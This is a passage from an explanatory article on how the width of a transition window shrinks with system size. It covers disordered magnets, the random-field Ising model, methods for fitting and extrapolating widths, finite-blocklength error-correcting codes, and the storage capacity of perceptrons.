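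Pázmándi and colleagues also gave an exception that does not depend on the averaging. Suppose N parts each have a random energy, evenly distributed between 0 and K, and the outcome occurs only if all N energies are below 1. For K above 1, the probability of the outcome is K^(−N), which falls from 90% to 10% as K rises by about 2.2/N. The distribution ends abruptly at K, so it violates the smoothness condition in the extended theorem. A single energy above 1 proves that K is above 1, so the argument that sampling noise hides small changes in K no longer applies.

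Aharony and colleagues replied that fixing the number of impurities does not change the exponents. They treated the restriction as an extra term in the energy and tracked that term while averaging the spins in ever larger blocks. The term changes with size L as L^((2−dν)/ν). If the term grew, the variance between samples would eventually become negative, which is impossible, so it must shrink. This requires ν > 2/d even when the number of impurities is fixed.

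But the shrinking can be extremely slow. When 2 − dν is about −0.01, the magnet would have to be roughly 10²⁰ times as wide to halve the term. In simulations by Aharony and colleagues, up to 90 sites across, samples with a fixed number of impurities varied less than the others. They attribute this to the slow approach, but they rely on theory for that conclusion, because the data would also fit a difference that never disappears, however large the magnet.

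In *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT*, Wilson proved a similar limit for problems of whether m random conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. Many conditions cannot affect the answer because they contain a variable that appears nowhere else. Even if m is fixed, the number of conditions that do matter varies by about √n, which keeps the window in m/n at least of order n^(−1/2) wide. In some other problems, nearly every condition matters. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) describes one, also a simple model of learning, whose window is only a bounded number of conditions wide.

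Later simulations give the objection some support. Balog and Uzelac (2012), in *Inhomogeneities on all scales at a phase transition altered by disorder*, studied a two-dimensional three-state Potts model with exactly one eighth or one quarter of its bonds missing. The window of a single sample narrowed as L^(−1.03) and L^(−1.01) respectively, while the spread of thresholds narrowed as L^(−0.88) and L^(−0.95). Fixing the number of missing bonds therefore did not remove the spread. The exponents differ by more than the statistical errors, but the difference is small. Between the smallest and largest systems simulated, 64 and 896 sites across, the ratio of the spread to the single-sample width grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5.

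Other results still conflict with the theorem. *Validity of Harris criterion for two-dimensional quantum spin systems with quenched disorder* (2019) reports exponents that break the limit under ordinary averaging for most of the stronger levels of randomness it covers. The theorem is proven, so either those magnets fall outside its conditions or they are too small to show the final exponent. Wilson's result makes it plausible that they are too small, because earlier simulations of his problem with three variables per condition had also suggested an impossible exponent, b of about 0.67.

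The theorem holds for averages over independently drawn samples under its stated conditions. It does not limit how sharply a single sample can change at its own threshold, so the width of that change must be measured separately.

### How randomness can remove a jump

Randomness can also turn a first-order transition into a continuous one. Yoseph Imry and Michael Wortis explained how in 1979, with an argument that Imry and Shang-keng Ma had used for random fields four years earlier. At a first-order transition, states A and B are equally favourable overall, but impurities favour A in some places and B in others. In a region of side ℓ with about ℓ^d impurities, these effects mostly cancel, leaving a net bias of order ℓ^(d/2) towards one state. Switching the region to that state lowers its energy by this much, but also creates a wall around it, which raises the energy in proportion to the region's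 surface, ℓ^(d−1).

In fewer than two dimensions, the gain grows faster with region size than the penalty does. Large enough regions then switch independently, so the system cannot switch as a whole. In more than two dimensions, the penalty grows faster, so weak randomness leaves the jump in place, although strong randomness can still destroy it. *Equilibrium Ensemble Approach to Disordered Systems I* mentions a rigorous proof that the three-dimensional Ising magnet keeps its magnetisation in weak random fields.

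Two dimensions are the borderline case, because the gain and the cost both grow as ℓ. Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved in 1989 that in two dimensions or fewer, any amount of randomness that acts directly on the jumping quantity removes the jump. If the order parameter can turn continuously, like a compass needle, the same holds up to four dimensions. The order parameter can then turn gradually across the whole region, which lowers the cost of the wall to about ℓ^(d−2), and this outgrows ℓ^(d/2) only above four dimensions.

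These results apply to infinite systems. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet with random fields, the length at which regions start to magnetize independently grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of coupling to randomness. In a magnet smaller than this length, the magnetization still appears to jump, so the window can narrow for a while as the magnet grows and then stop narrowing.

The kind of randomness determines what replaces the jump. In a two-dimensional Potts model with many states, random bonds make the transition continuous, so a threshold remains. Random fields leave a two-dimensional Ising magnet with no transition when an outside field reverses it. Different patches reverse at different fields, and a larger magnet has more patches, so the range of fields over which it reverses does not narrow with size.

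### The width floor

The patches illustrate how variety creates a width floor. Suppose a system has N parts, and each part switches at its own value of x regardless of what the others do. If these thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of parts that have switched at x is approximately

Φ((x − μ)/σ).

This share is 10% at μ − 1.28σ and 90% at μ + 1.28σ, so

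w = 2.56σ.

The width of the window does not depend on the number of parts. If the thresholds are centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the total rises from 10% to 90% between about 37 and 63, whether there are a thousand parts or a billion. Adding parts makes the curve smoother, because random deviations shrink as 1/√N, but not steeper.

Making the parts sharper does not narrow the window much either. If each part responds gradually, along a curve shaped like Φ with its own spread s, the total width is 2.56√(σ² + s²). Making every part perfectly abrupt removes s but still leaves a width of 2.56σ. The parts could be grains in a magnet or research tasks of different difficulty.

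The voters in the majority vote also had different thresholds, spread evenly between 0 and 1, yet the window narrowed as 1/√N because the order parameter was the majority's verdict. The verdict depends only on whether the share of voters who are right exceeds one half, so it switches within a narrow range of p. The share itself rises linearly with p and has a width of 0.8 in any large electorate. The window for a total over many different parts therefore has a minimum width, but the window for a decision based on the same parts may not.

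The total is also self-averaging, so large samples with the same distribution of thresholds all have nearly the same wide curve, rather than narrow curves in different places.

### Coupling against variety

The floor of 2.56σ assumes that parts respond separately. If each part that switches pushes others to switch, the total can change over a much smaller range. *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, by Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues, examines the competition between this coupling and the variety among parts in the *random-field Ising model*. Each spin i responds to a frozen random field f_i, the outside field H and a pull of strength J towards the direction of its neighbours. There is no thermal noise, so as H slowly rises, a spin flips from down to up when the sum of these influences turns positive. Its flip may trigger others in an *avalanche*.

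The version in which every spin acts equally on every other has an exact solution. Let the random fields have standard deviation R, and let u be the share of spins that point up. The average magnetisation is 2u − 1, so each spin feels J(2u − 1) + f_i + H, and

u = Φ((H + J(2u − 1))/R).

Solving for H gives 1.28R − 0.8J at u = 90% and the opposite value at u = 10%. The width is therefore

w = 2.56R − 1.6J.

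Without coupling, the minimum width of the window is the same as before, with R in place of σ. Coupling reduces this minimum, and beyond a certain coupling strength, part of the change becomes a jump.

| Coupling J | Flips that one flip triggers directly, at the midpoint | Width | Behaviour as the field rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.56R | smooth |
| 0.5R | 0.4 | 1.76R | smooth |
| R | 0.8 | 0.96R | smooth |
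| 1.25R | 1.0 | 0.56R | on the verge of a jump |
| 1.5R | 1.2 | 0.16R | jump from 27% to 90% |

The second column explains the change. One flip raises the field on every other spin by 2J/N, which at the midpoint flips 0.8J/R further spins on average. When J = R, each flip triggers an average of 0.8 others, and the chain ends after five flips on average. Above J = 1.25R, each flip triggers more than one other on average, and a single avalanche can flip a finite share of the spins, however large the system is.

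The same competition appears when spins interact only with their nearest neighbours. Sethna and colleagues simulated cubes of 216,000 spins with J = 1. The magnetisation jumped at R = 2 but changed smoothly at R = 2.6, and they put the boundary at about 2.21. *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling*, by Dahmen and Sethna, describes how the jump shrinks to zero as the randomness approaches this boundary. Sethna and colleagues give the real example of an iron-nickel alloy whose crystal structure changes either gradually or in a burst, depending on its grain size.

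Strong coupling removes the floor, but the field at which a finite system jumps still depends on its particular random fields. The extended theorem applies because raising H is equivalent to raising every f_i by the same amount. For normally distributed random fields, the 10–90 range of the jump points across samples is at least 1.6R/√N. The jump also depends on the direction of the sweep, since a falling field reverses the spins at a lower value than a rising one. The model therefore describes systems with too little noise to reach equilibrium, and its jump is not the equilibrium transition of the same magnet.

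### A working formula

A simple formula combines the floor with the narrowing:

w(N) = w_floor + A·N^(−b).

A sets the scale of the shrinking term. If the parts of the system are separate, w_floor is 2.56σ, but strong coupling between them can reduce it to zero. A clean system can also have a positive w_floor if the chosen order parameter changes gradually even at infinite size, as the magnetisation of the two-dimensional Ising model does. For averages over independently drawn samples, b is normally at most 1/2.

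The two terms are equal when N = (A/w_floor)^(1/b). In much smaller systems the second term dominates, and the window narrows almost as N^(−b). In much larger ones the floor dominates, and further growth has little effect. With A = 1.28, b = 1/2 and a floor of 0.05, the terms are equal at about 655 units. A system a hundred times larger has a width of 0.055, close to the limit of 0.05 for an infinite system. Narrowing the window below that limit would require less variety or stronger coupling.

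The formula w_floor + AN^(−b) is an approximation. If the whole set of thresholds also shifts by a normally distributed amount from sample to sample, the width is √(w_floor² + A²N^(−2b)), and the simple sum overstates it by up to 41%, with the largest error when the two terms are equal. A single power of N is accurate only in large systems, and A, b and the floor can all change if growth alters the variety of the parts or the coupling between them.

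## How is a width measured and extrapolated to larger systems?

The formula w(N) = w_floor + A·N^(−b) has three unknowns, and theory seldom supplies all of them. To estimate how sharp a threshold will be in a system too large to test, researchers measure the width in smaller systems and extrapolate. A careful version of the procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a size variable that enlarges one family of systems and changes nothing else.
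2. Fix a definition of the width before looking at the data.
3. At each of several sizes, measure the output at many values of x inside the window and at a few on either side.
4. Repeat the measurements with fresh randomness.
5. Fit a formula for how the widths, or the whole curves, depend on size.
6. Fit a rival formula to the same data, and see which one better predicts the largest size when the fit leaves that size out.
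7. Only then extrapolate.

The first step is easy for a cubic magnet, which can grow equally in all directions. It is harder for a neural network, which can gain layers, units per layer or training data, because the width of its window may depend differently on each. If the larger system also has a new design, nobody can tell how much of the change in width comes from size. The later steps also leave room for judgement. According to *autoScale.py* (2009), the guide to a program that automates such fits, computational physicists had not agreed on a proper method.

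### The width of one curve

A common way to obtain the width is to fit a logistic curve,

y(x) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)/(1 + exp(−(x − x_m)/s)),

where y₀ and y₁ are the levels on either side of the window, x_m is the midpoint and s sets the steepness. The curve has made 10% of its change at x_m − 2.20s and 90% at x_m + 2.20s, so

w = 4.39s.

The steepest slope is (y₁ − y₀)/(4s), so the width also equals 1.10 times the height of the change divided by that slope.

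First-order transitions between two states follow this curve exactly, and the normal curve Φ is very close to it. The fit can mislead if the change is lopsided or comes in two steps, or if the data don't reach the flat parts. For example, if a system's accuracy levels off at 80% but the analyst assumes it will reach 100%, the fitted window extends to a 90% point that the system never reaches. The width also depends on the scale of x. If x is the base-10 logarithm of computing power, a width of 1 means a tenfold increase in computing power.

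Coarse sampling makes a window look too wide. Suppose an experimenter measures the output at steps of 0.05 in x and joins the points with straight lines. A perfect jump between two points then looks like a ramp with a 10–90 width of 0.04. If one point falls in the middle of a very narrow window, the apparent width is 0.08. As the system grows, the measured width stops shrinking somewhere between these values, which looks just like a width floor. A logistic fit doesn't solve the problem, because with no points inside the window, every sufficiently small s fits equally well and the data give only an upper limit on the width. The measurement spacing therefore has to shrink along with the window.

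Too few runs can have the same effect. Suppose each run succeeds or fails, and the experimenter makes 10 runs at each of many closely spaced values of x, about 20 of them within the true window. The simplest rule is to start the window at the first value where at least 10% of runs succeed and end it at the last value where at most 90% do. A single chance success is then enough to start the window too early, and a single chance failure is enough to end it too late. If the true curve is logistic, these errors roughly double the measured width on average. Fitting a curve to all the points avoids most of the bias.

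Having few runs can also make the window too narrow. If each run switches abruptly at its own value of x, and these values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true width is 2.56σ. Averaging only two runs gives a width equal to the distance between their switching points, which is 1.13σ on average. With n such runs, an estimate of the width based on the standard deviation of their switching points has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 22% for 10 runs, 10% for 50, and 3% for about 550.

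### Data collapse

*Data collapse* assumes that the curves for all sizes share one shape but, unlike a logistic fit, doesn't require specifying that shape in advance. For an output that becomes a step in the infinite-size limit, the curve in the scaling form depends only on the product N^b (x − x_c). An analyst plots every measurement against this product and adjusts b and x_c until the curves for different sizes coincide. If the height of the curve also changes with size, as it does for a susceptibility, the analyst first divides the measurements by L^(κ/ν).

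Programs can do this more consistently than people can by eye. *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* proposes a measure of the mismatch that is zero for a perfect collapse. Minimising it recovered the exact exponents of two solved models. *Resolving Quantum Criticality in the Honeycomb Hubbard Model* (2026) models the common curve as a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical description of smooth curves, so nobody has to choose a formula for it.

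Even a convincing collapse is fairly weak evidence for an exponent's value. *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011) reports that clearly different values of one exponent gave collapses of similar quality, and raises the possibility that collapses are not a reliable check on exponents.

The main difficulty is that the scaling form is exact only for infinitely large systems. Finite systems need *corrections to scaling*, extra terms that shrink as the system grows. Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005), in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*, simulated three-dimensional Ising magnets between 4 and 14 spins across. After an ordinary collapse, the curves for different sizes had not quite merged when magnified. The collapse put the transition temperature at 4.500 ± 0.002, in units of the coupling strength, and ν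 at 0.60 ± 0.01. Much larger simulations put the temperature at 4.5115, almost six error bars away.

Beach and colleagues kept the idea of a common curve F, but let its height and position vary slightly with size:

Q(x, L) = L^(κ/ν) (1 + cL^(−ω)) F(L^(1/ν)(x − x_c) − dL^(−φ/ν)).

The numbers c and d set the strength of the corrections, and ω and φ/ν determine how quickly they fade. With these terms, the same small magnets gave a temperature of 4.5114 ± 0.0002, nearly as accurate as earlier results from magnets up to 115 spins across. The method did less well on ν, the exponent that determines the width, giving 0.625 ± 0.001, which is five error bars below the accepted value of 0.630. The four extra parameters let the formula fit more kinds of data, but they can absorb part of the effect of ν.

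One check is to repeat the fit without the smallest systems. *Unconventional entanglement scaling and quantum criticality in the long-range spin-one Heisenberg chain* (2026) describes doing this with data collapses over a sliding window of system sizes. Each window's estimate is plotted against the inverse of its smallest size, and extrapolating the trend gives the value for an infinite system. If the estimates keep drifting as the smallest systems are removed, corrections to scaling still matter.

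A small error in the exponent is tolerable when extrapolating a width. The uncorrected ν of 0.60 gives b = 0.556 instead of 0.529, which makes the predicted width about 30% too small after a millionfold increase in N. Overlooking a floor below which the width stops shrinking can cause a much larger error.

### Crossings and peaks

Many physicists replace the Binder ratio g with the *Binder cumulant*, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), which is two thirds of g. Like those of g, its curves for different sizes cross near x_c, so analysts can find the threshold without knowing any exponents. The slopes at the crossing then give ν. Doubling L multiplies the slope by 2^(1/ν), so

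1/ν = log₂(slope at size 2L / slope at size L).

Curves that cross in one place and keep getting steeper are good evidence of a real transition. If the curve of U cannot narrow below a certain width, the ratio of the slopes instead falls towards 1 as the system grows.

In small systems, corrections to scaling shift the crossing points away from the true threshold, x_c. *Phase boundary near a magnetic percolation transition* (2020) explains that the crossing of the curves for sizes L and cL, with c fixed, moves towards x_c as L increases. Beach and colleagues showed that it converges faster than L^(−1/ν), the rate at which the window narrows. The crossings therefore locate the threshold better than a point at a fixed height on one curve, such as its midpoint, which usually approaches x_c only at that rate.

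*Crossover Scaling of Binder Cumulant and its application in Non-reciprocal Sandpiles* (2026) reports that ν can also be obtained from how U changes further from the threshold, and that this method is less sensitive to errors in the threshold and to corrections to scaling. Either way, the Binder cumulant requires the full distribution of m at each x, and rare large values matter because m is raised to the fourth power. Researchers have also looked for Binder crossings in *grokking*, in which a neural network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

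Fluctuations offer a further test. Inside the window, some runs are on one side of the threshold and some on the other, so the variance of the order parameter has a peak. The growth of N times this variance helps to identify the kind of change:

- At a first-order transition, the variance at the midpoint stays near a quarter of the squared jump, so the peak grows in proportion to N.
- At a continuous transition, the peak grows as L^(κ/ν). For the susceptibility of the two-dimensional Ising model this is L^(7/4), or N^(7/8).
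- If the parts respond independently, the variance falls as 1/N and the peak stops growing.

The height of the peak at a continuous transition gives κ/ν, but not ν itself. How the window narrows can be found from the width of the peak, which shrinks as L^(−1/ν), or from the steepest slope of the Binder cumulant. *Critical properties of Ising model on Sierpinski fractals* notes that this slope grows as L^(1/ν) plus corrections.

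In a system with frozen randomness, each sample can switch abruptly at its own threshold. The variance between samples can then produce a large peak by itself, so analysts have to calculate that variance separately from the average variance within a sample.

### Error bars

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would change if somebody repeated the experiment. Each bootstrap set contains n runs drawn at random with replacement from the n runs at one size, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The error bar is the standard deviation of the widths calculated from perhaps 1,000 such sets. Carrying each set through the whole calculation gives an error bar for b or for an extrapolated width.

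*Stability of the symmetry-protected topological phase and Ising transitions* (2025) uses 100 rounds and redraws the measured points along the curve in each. *Resolving Quantum Criticality in the Honeycomb Hubbard Model* instead uses 1,000 rounds that add random noise to each point in line with its measurement error, then tests whether the final curve fits the data.

Measurements that share randomness have to be resampled together. If one run supplies a whole curve, its points tend to be too high or too low together, and resampling them separately gives the wrong error. *Phase boundary near a magnetic percolation transition* deals with this by repeating the crossing analysis on whole sets of curves. The crossings can also be correlated. *Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016) points out that if a fit uses the size pairs (16, 32) and (32, 64), an error in the curve for size 32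 affects both crossings.

The bootstrap also needs enough runs to draw from. Three runs give only ten different sets, all drawn from the same three results. The bootstrap can't detect a wrong formula either, because every round uses the same one. An error bar can therefore be far smaller than the actual error, as it was for the magnets that Beach and colleagues studied.

Choices made before the fit can affect the result more than the scatter in the data does. In *A machine-learning study of phase transitions in Ising, Blume-Capel, and Ising-metamagnet models*, Babu and Pandit (2025) trained neural networks to classify a two-dimensional magnet as above or below its transition temperature, and used their output as the order parameter. Collapsing the curves for magnets L spins across, with L from 12 to 30, gave a window whose width in temperature shrinks as L^(−1.03), close to the exact L^(−1).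 When they varied the magnetic field instead, the exponent's magnitude was 1.84 ± 0.01, compared with the exact 1.875.

The second error bar is much too small, because estimates of the field exponent from networks saved at different stages of training varied by about 0.1. Babu and Pandit also chose networks whose estimates were close to the known values. Their results show that a network's output can follow finite-size scaling, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a system with unknown exponents.

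### An invented extrapolation

The following widths are invented. Suppose an experimenter measures 0.30, 0.163 and 0.12 in systems of 10³, 10⁴ and 10⁵ units, and wants to know the width at 10⁹. A straight line through the logarithms of the data gives a pure power law,

w = 1.13·N^(−0.199).

A rival formula has a floor and the exponent of the majority vote:

w = 0.10 + 6.32·N^(−1/2).

Both have two adjustable numbers.

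| N | Invented measurement | Pure power law | Floor plus N^(−1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| 10⁴ | 0.163 | 0.180 | 0.163 |
| 10⁵ | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| 10⁶ | none | 0.072 | 0.106 |
| 10⁹ | none | 0.018 | 0.100 |

The power law is within 11% of every measured width, but its prediction for 10⁹ units is less than a fifth of the other prediction. If each measured width has an error of 10%, which requires about 50 runs per size, a standard statistical test does not reject the power law. The test clearly rejects it when the errors are 3%, which requires about 550 runs per size.

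The width shrinks with an exponent of 0.265 between 10³ and 10⁴ units, but only 0.133 between 10⁴ and 10⁵. A pure power law would have the same exponent in both ranges. The drop suggests that the width is approaching a floor, although corrections to scaling can also make the exponent fall.

Measuring one larger system would help more than repeating the runs at the existing sizes. At 10⁶ units the two predictions differ by nearly 50%, so even a measurement with a 10% error would probably distinguish them. This is also why step 6 of the procedure leaves out the largest size. Adding adjustable numbers to a formula nearly always improves its fit, but not necessarily its predictions. If the experimenter lets the floor, A and b all vary, the formula can fit these three widths exactly, so fitting them doesn't test the formula.

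A good fit with a floor doesn't prove that the floor exists. The formula

w = 5.39·N^(−1/2) + 0.183·N^(−0.05)

has no floor, since both terms eventually vanish. Yet it matches the first and last measurements and misses the middle one by only 4%. For 10⁹ units it predicts 0.065. Three sizes that span a factor of 100 cannot settle what happens after growth by another factor of 10,000. The honest answer for 10⁹ is therefore a range, unless there is an independent reason to expect a floor, such as measured differences between the parts. Physicists who studied the perceptron, one of the simplest learning models, made a mistake of extrapolation despite having far better data than this.

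### Error-correcting codes

Engineers who design error-correcting codes rarely need to extrapolate, because theory gives them the exponent and the constant in the scaling law for the width. A code protects a k-bit message by transmitting it as a longer string of n bits. The rate R = k/n is the control parameter, the probability that the receiver decodes the wrong message is the order parameter, and n is the system size.

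Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a noisy channel has a *capacity* C. As n grows without bound, the best codes make the chance of an error vanish at any rate below C, while above C an error becomes certain. At finite n this threshold has a width. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, showed that the highest rate with an error probability of at most ε is approximately

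R ≈ C − √(V/n)·Q^(−1)(ε).

Q^(−1)(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The channel's *dispersion* V measures how much the information from one received bit varies.

The simplest example is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with a fixed probability. Suppose this probability is 0.11. A bit that arrives unchanged provides log₂(2 × 0.89) = 0.832 bits of information about what the sender transmitted. A flipped bit provides log₂(2 × 0.11) = −2.184 bits, a negative amount because it misleads the receiver. The mean of the two is the capacity and their variance is the dispersion:

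C = 0.89 × 0.832 − 0.11 × 2.184 = 0.500

V = 0.89 × 0.11 × (0.832 + 2.184)² = 0.891.

Over n bits, the total information is approximately normal, with mean nC and standard deviation √(nV). Decoding fails if the total is less than the nR bits in the message. Requiring this to happen with probability ε gives the formula for R, and *A simpler derivation of the coding theorem* (2012) follows essentially this route. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, Q^(−1)(ε) is 3.09, so

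R ≈ 0.500 − √(0.891/1,000) × 3.09 = 0.408.

A thousand transmitted bits can therefore carry about 408 message bits, well below the 500 that the capacity suggests.

Nobody can search all possible codes for the best one, but theorists can check this prediction closely by proving that a code of a certain size must exist and that no code above a slightly larger size can. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put the true maximum in this example between 414 and 416 bits. *Coding in the Finite-Blocklength Regime* (2015) gives a version of the formula with an extra term, log₂(n)/(2n), which raises the estimate from 408 to 413 bits.

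The same formula gives the width of the window. The best code's error probability rises from 10% to 90% over a range of rates equal to

w ≈ 2.56·√(V/n),

which is 0.077 for a thousand bits and 0.0077 for a hundred thousand. The width exponent is 1/2, as in the majority vote, and for the same reason: the noise affects each bit independently.

Polyanskiy and colleagues found that, for this channel and error probability, the formula for R is very accurate above about 200 transmitted bits, and in more demanding cases above about 800. Real codes often have lengths in this range. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists industrial automation and remote healthcare as uses that need short, reliable messages. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) recommends the formula as a target for designers and notes that some well-known short codes come very close to it.

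The formula also corrected how engineers judged existing codes. Polyanskiy and colleagues compared the rates of one family of codes with the best possible rate at each length and found a roughly constant relative gap. Engineers had compared the rates with the capacity, which made longer codes seem closer to the optimum, but most of that apparent improvement was a finite-size effect. For the best codes of the time, about half of the shortfall from capacity was unavoidable at their length.

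These predictions work because the channel is known and its noise is independent from bit to bit. If the noise level varies between messages, the window cannot shrink below a certain width. Suppose half of all messages go through a channel that flips 10% of bits and half through one that flips 12%. The capacities are 0.531 and 0.471. At any code rate between them, about half of all long messages fail, so the window never becomes narrower than 0.06, however long the code is.

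## What do solvable models of learning show?

The *perceptron*, a single artificial neuron with N inputs, is one of the simplest models of learning. One version has a threshold whose width follows from an exact formula. The perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a *weight*, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose we draw P random input patterns and assign each an output by tossing a coin. The perceptron can *store* the set if some choice of weights gives every pattern its assigned output. The control parameter is the number of patterns per weight, α = P/N, and the order parameter is the chance that suitable weights exist. In the infinite-size limit, this chance drops from 1 to 0 at a single value of α, the *storage capacity*.

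### Cover's formula

Thomas Cover published the exact chance that continuous weights can store a set of patterns in 1965. The weights define a plane through the origin in the N-dimensional space of inputs, and they store the set if this plane separates the patterns with output +1 from the others. Let C(P, N) be the number of ways of assigning outputs to P patterns for which such a plane exists.

Now add one more pattern. Each assignment that worked before still works with at least one output for the new pattern. It works with both outputs if the plane can pass exactly through the new pattern, because a slight tilt then puts the pattern on either side. Forcing the plane through a point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(P, N−1) assignments. Therefore

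C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. Solving it and dividing by the 2^P possible assignments gives the form that Nadler and Fink (1997), in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, use:

chance of storage = 2^(1−P) × [sum of the binomial coefficients (P−1 choose i) for i from 0 to N−1].

The distribution of the inputs doesn't matter, as long as no N patterns lie in one plane through the origin.

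This expression is also the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, and getting at most N − 1 heads is exactly as likely as getting at least N. The chance of storage is therefore one half at α = 2 for every N, and this value of α is the storage capacity.

The coin also gives the width. If an experimenter adds patterns one at a time, the number that the perceptron can store has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed for N heads. That number is a sum of N independent waiting times, each with mean 2 and variance 2. It therefore has a mean of 2N and a standard deviation of √(2N), and its 10–90 range is 2.56√(2N), or about 3.6√N patterns. In terms of α,

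w ≈ 3.6/√N,

which is 0.36 for 100 weights and 0.0036 for a million. The width exponent is 1/2. As in the majority vote, each run switches only once, so this width is entirely a spread between runs.

In *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*, Korutcheva and Tonchev also measured the shift. They placed the centre of the window where the curve is steepest and found that its distance from 2 shrinks as 1/N. At N = 100 the shift is about 0.01, a thirty-sixth of the width, and this fraction falls as N grows. They treat the transition as first-order because the chance of storage jumps in the infinite-size limit. In a clean first-order transition the width shrinks as 1/N, but here it does not, because every set of patterns has its own threshold.

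For perceptrons with more general outputs, Korutcheva and Tonchev obtained only an upper bound on the chance of storage. They inferred limits on the exponents from this bound, but the inference is doubtful because a curve that lies below another can be much steeper or much flatter.

### The dispute over binary weights

Cover's argument fails if every weight must be +1 or −1, because the plane can no longer tilt slightly. There are 2^N possible settings, and each pattern rules out half of them on average. The expected number of settings that survive P patterns is therefore 2^(N−P), which falls below 1 when P exceeds N, so the capacity is at most 1. The true capacity is lower, because rare pattern sets with very many solutions inflate the average. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated a capacity of 0.833 using the replica method, a technique for averaging over frozen randomness that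 often gives correct results but doesn't prove them.

Nadler and Fink tried to check this value by simulating networks with up to 30 inputs and going through every setting of the weights, more than a billion at N = 30. At each point they tested about 1,000 random pattern sets. The curves for different sizes seemed to cross near α = 0.8, and from a data collapse they estimated the capacity at 0.796 ± 0.010, with b about 0.60. The theoretical value, 0.833, is nearly four error bars higher. They concluded that, if finite-size scaling held, the calculation behind the theoretical value was inadequate.

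Nadler and Fink also reasonably criticized earlier simulations, some of which had found capacities close to 0.833. Several had extrapolated the point where half of all sets are storable along a straight line in 1/N. In Nadler and Fink's fit, the chance of storage at the capacity is 0.70, and the gap between the halfway point and the capacity shrinks only as N^(−0.6), so a straight-line extrapolation in 1/N would give the wrong capacity.

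In *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"*, Schröder and Urbanczik went up to 42 inputs with a better search. Their program fixes the weights one at a time. After each choice, it checks whether the remaining weights could still store the set if allowed any value between −1 and 1. If not, the program discards every setting that begins with those choices. The running time grows roughly as 2^(N/3) instead of 2^N, which allowed at least 30,000 trials per point.

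Their main objection is to the scaling form, which makes the chance of storage depend only on N^b (α − α_c), where α_c is the capacity. At a fixed α, this product moves in one direction as N grows, so the chance of storage must either rise or fall steadily. At α = 0.8, however, the chance changed direction. The scaling form therefore does not hold at these sizes, and Nadler and Fink had no basis for extrapolating from them.

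Schröder and Urbanczik also argued that the capacity exceeds 0.810. At α = 0.810, the chance of storage rose from 0.6660 ± 0.0007 with 21 inputs to 0.6696 ± 0.0020 with 42. This is weaker evidence, because the rise is only 1.7 standard errors. They offered no estimate of their own and doubted that anyone could extract a precise one from such small networks.

Later mathematical work supports the theoretical value. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, Ding and Sun (2018) proved that the capacity is at least the value Krauth and Mézard calculated, provided that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum at zero. In *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, Huang (2024) proved a matching upper bound under a similar condition, and cites a rigorous upper bound of 0.847. If both conditions hold, Nadler and Fink's estimate was wrong by almost four times its stated error.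 They calculated that error with a bootstrap, which does not account for error from using a wrong formula.

Their width exponent is probably wrong too. *Critical Window of The Symmetric Perceptron* (Altschuler, 2022) cites a conjecture by Ding and Sun that the window is of order √N patterns wide, which would make b equal to 1/2. The best general theorem is far weaker, limiting the window to N/(log log N)^(1/10) patterns. For a billion weights, and ignoring constant factors, that is only about 10% less than N.

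### A window that stays eleven constraints wide

A small change to the binary perceptron makes its window much narrower. In the *symmetric binary perceptron*, the weighted sum for each pattern must lie between −κ√N and κ√N, instead of having a given sign. The problem resembles dividing N people into two teams that are nearly equal in strength, height and every other trait on a list, where each trait is one constraint and κ sets the tolerance.

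A random setting of the weights meets one constraint with probability p, which is 68% if κ = 1. The expected number of settings that meet P constraints is 2^N p^P. This falls to 1 at

P/N = −ln 2/ln p,

or 1.82 for κ = 1. In the ordinary binary perceptron the same kind of estimate gives 1, well above the true capacity. In the symmetric model it gives the exact threshold, as two groups of mathematicians proved independently.

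Altschuler then proved that the window is at most of order log N constraints wide. Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron*, removed the logarithm from this bound and derived the full distribution of the threshold. For κ = 1, their formula gives a 10–90 width of about 11 constraints at any large N. Measured in P/N, the width is about 11/N, so b = 1.

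| Number of weights | Window with continuous weights (patterns) | Window of the symmetric binary perceptron, κ = 1 (constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 11 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 115,000 | 11 |

Sah and Sawhney obtain this result by stopping slightly before the threshold, with a small multiple of log N constraints still to be added. Few solutions are left by then, and any two that aren't mirror images agree on about half of their weights, as unrelated solutions would. Each further constraint therefore eliminates each mirror pair with probability 1 − p, almost independently of the others.

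The number of constraints it takes to eliminate the last solution depends only on the logarithm of the number of solutions left. When κ = 1, a sample with twice as many solutions as another lasts about 1.8 constraints longer. The logarithm of the number of solutions varies between samples with a standard deviation of only about 1.1 for κ = 1, and this does not grow with N. The threshold therefore varies by a few constraints in a network of any size.

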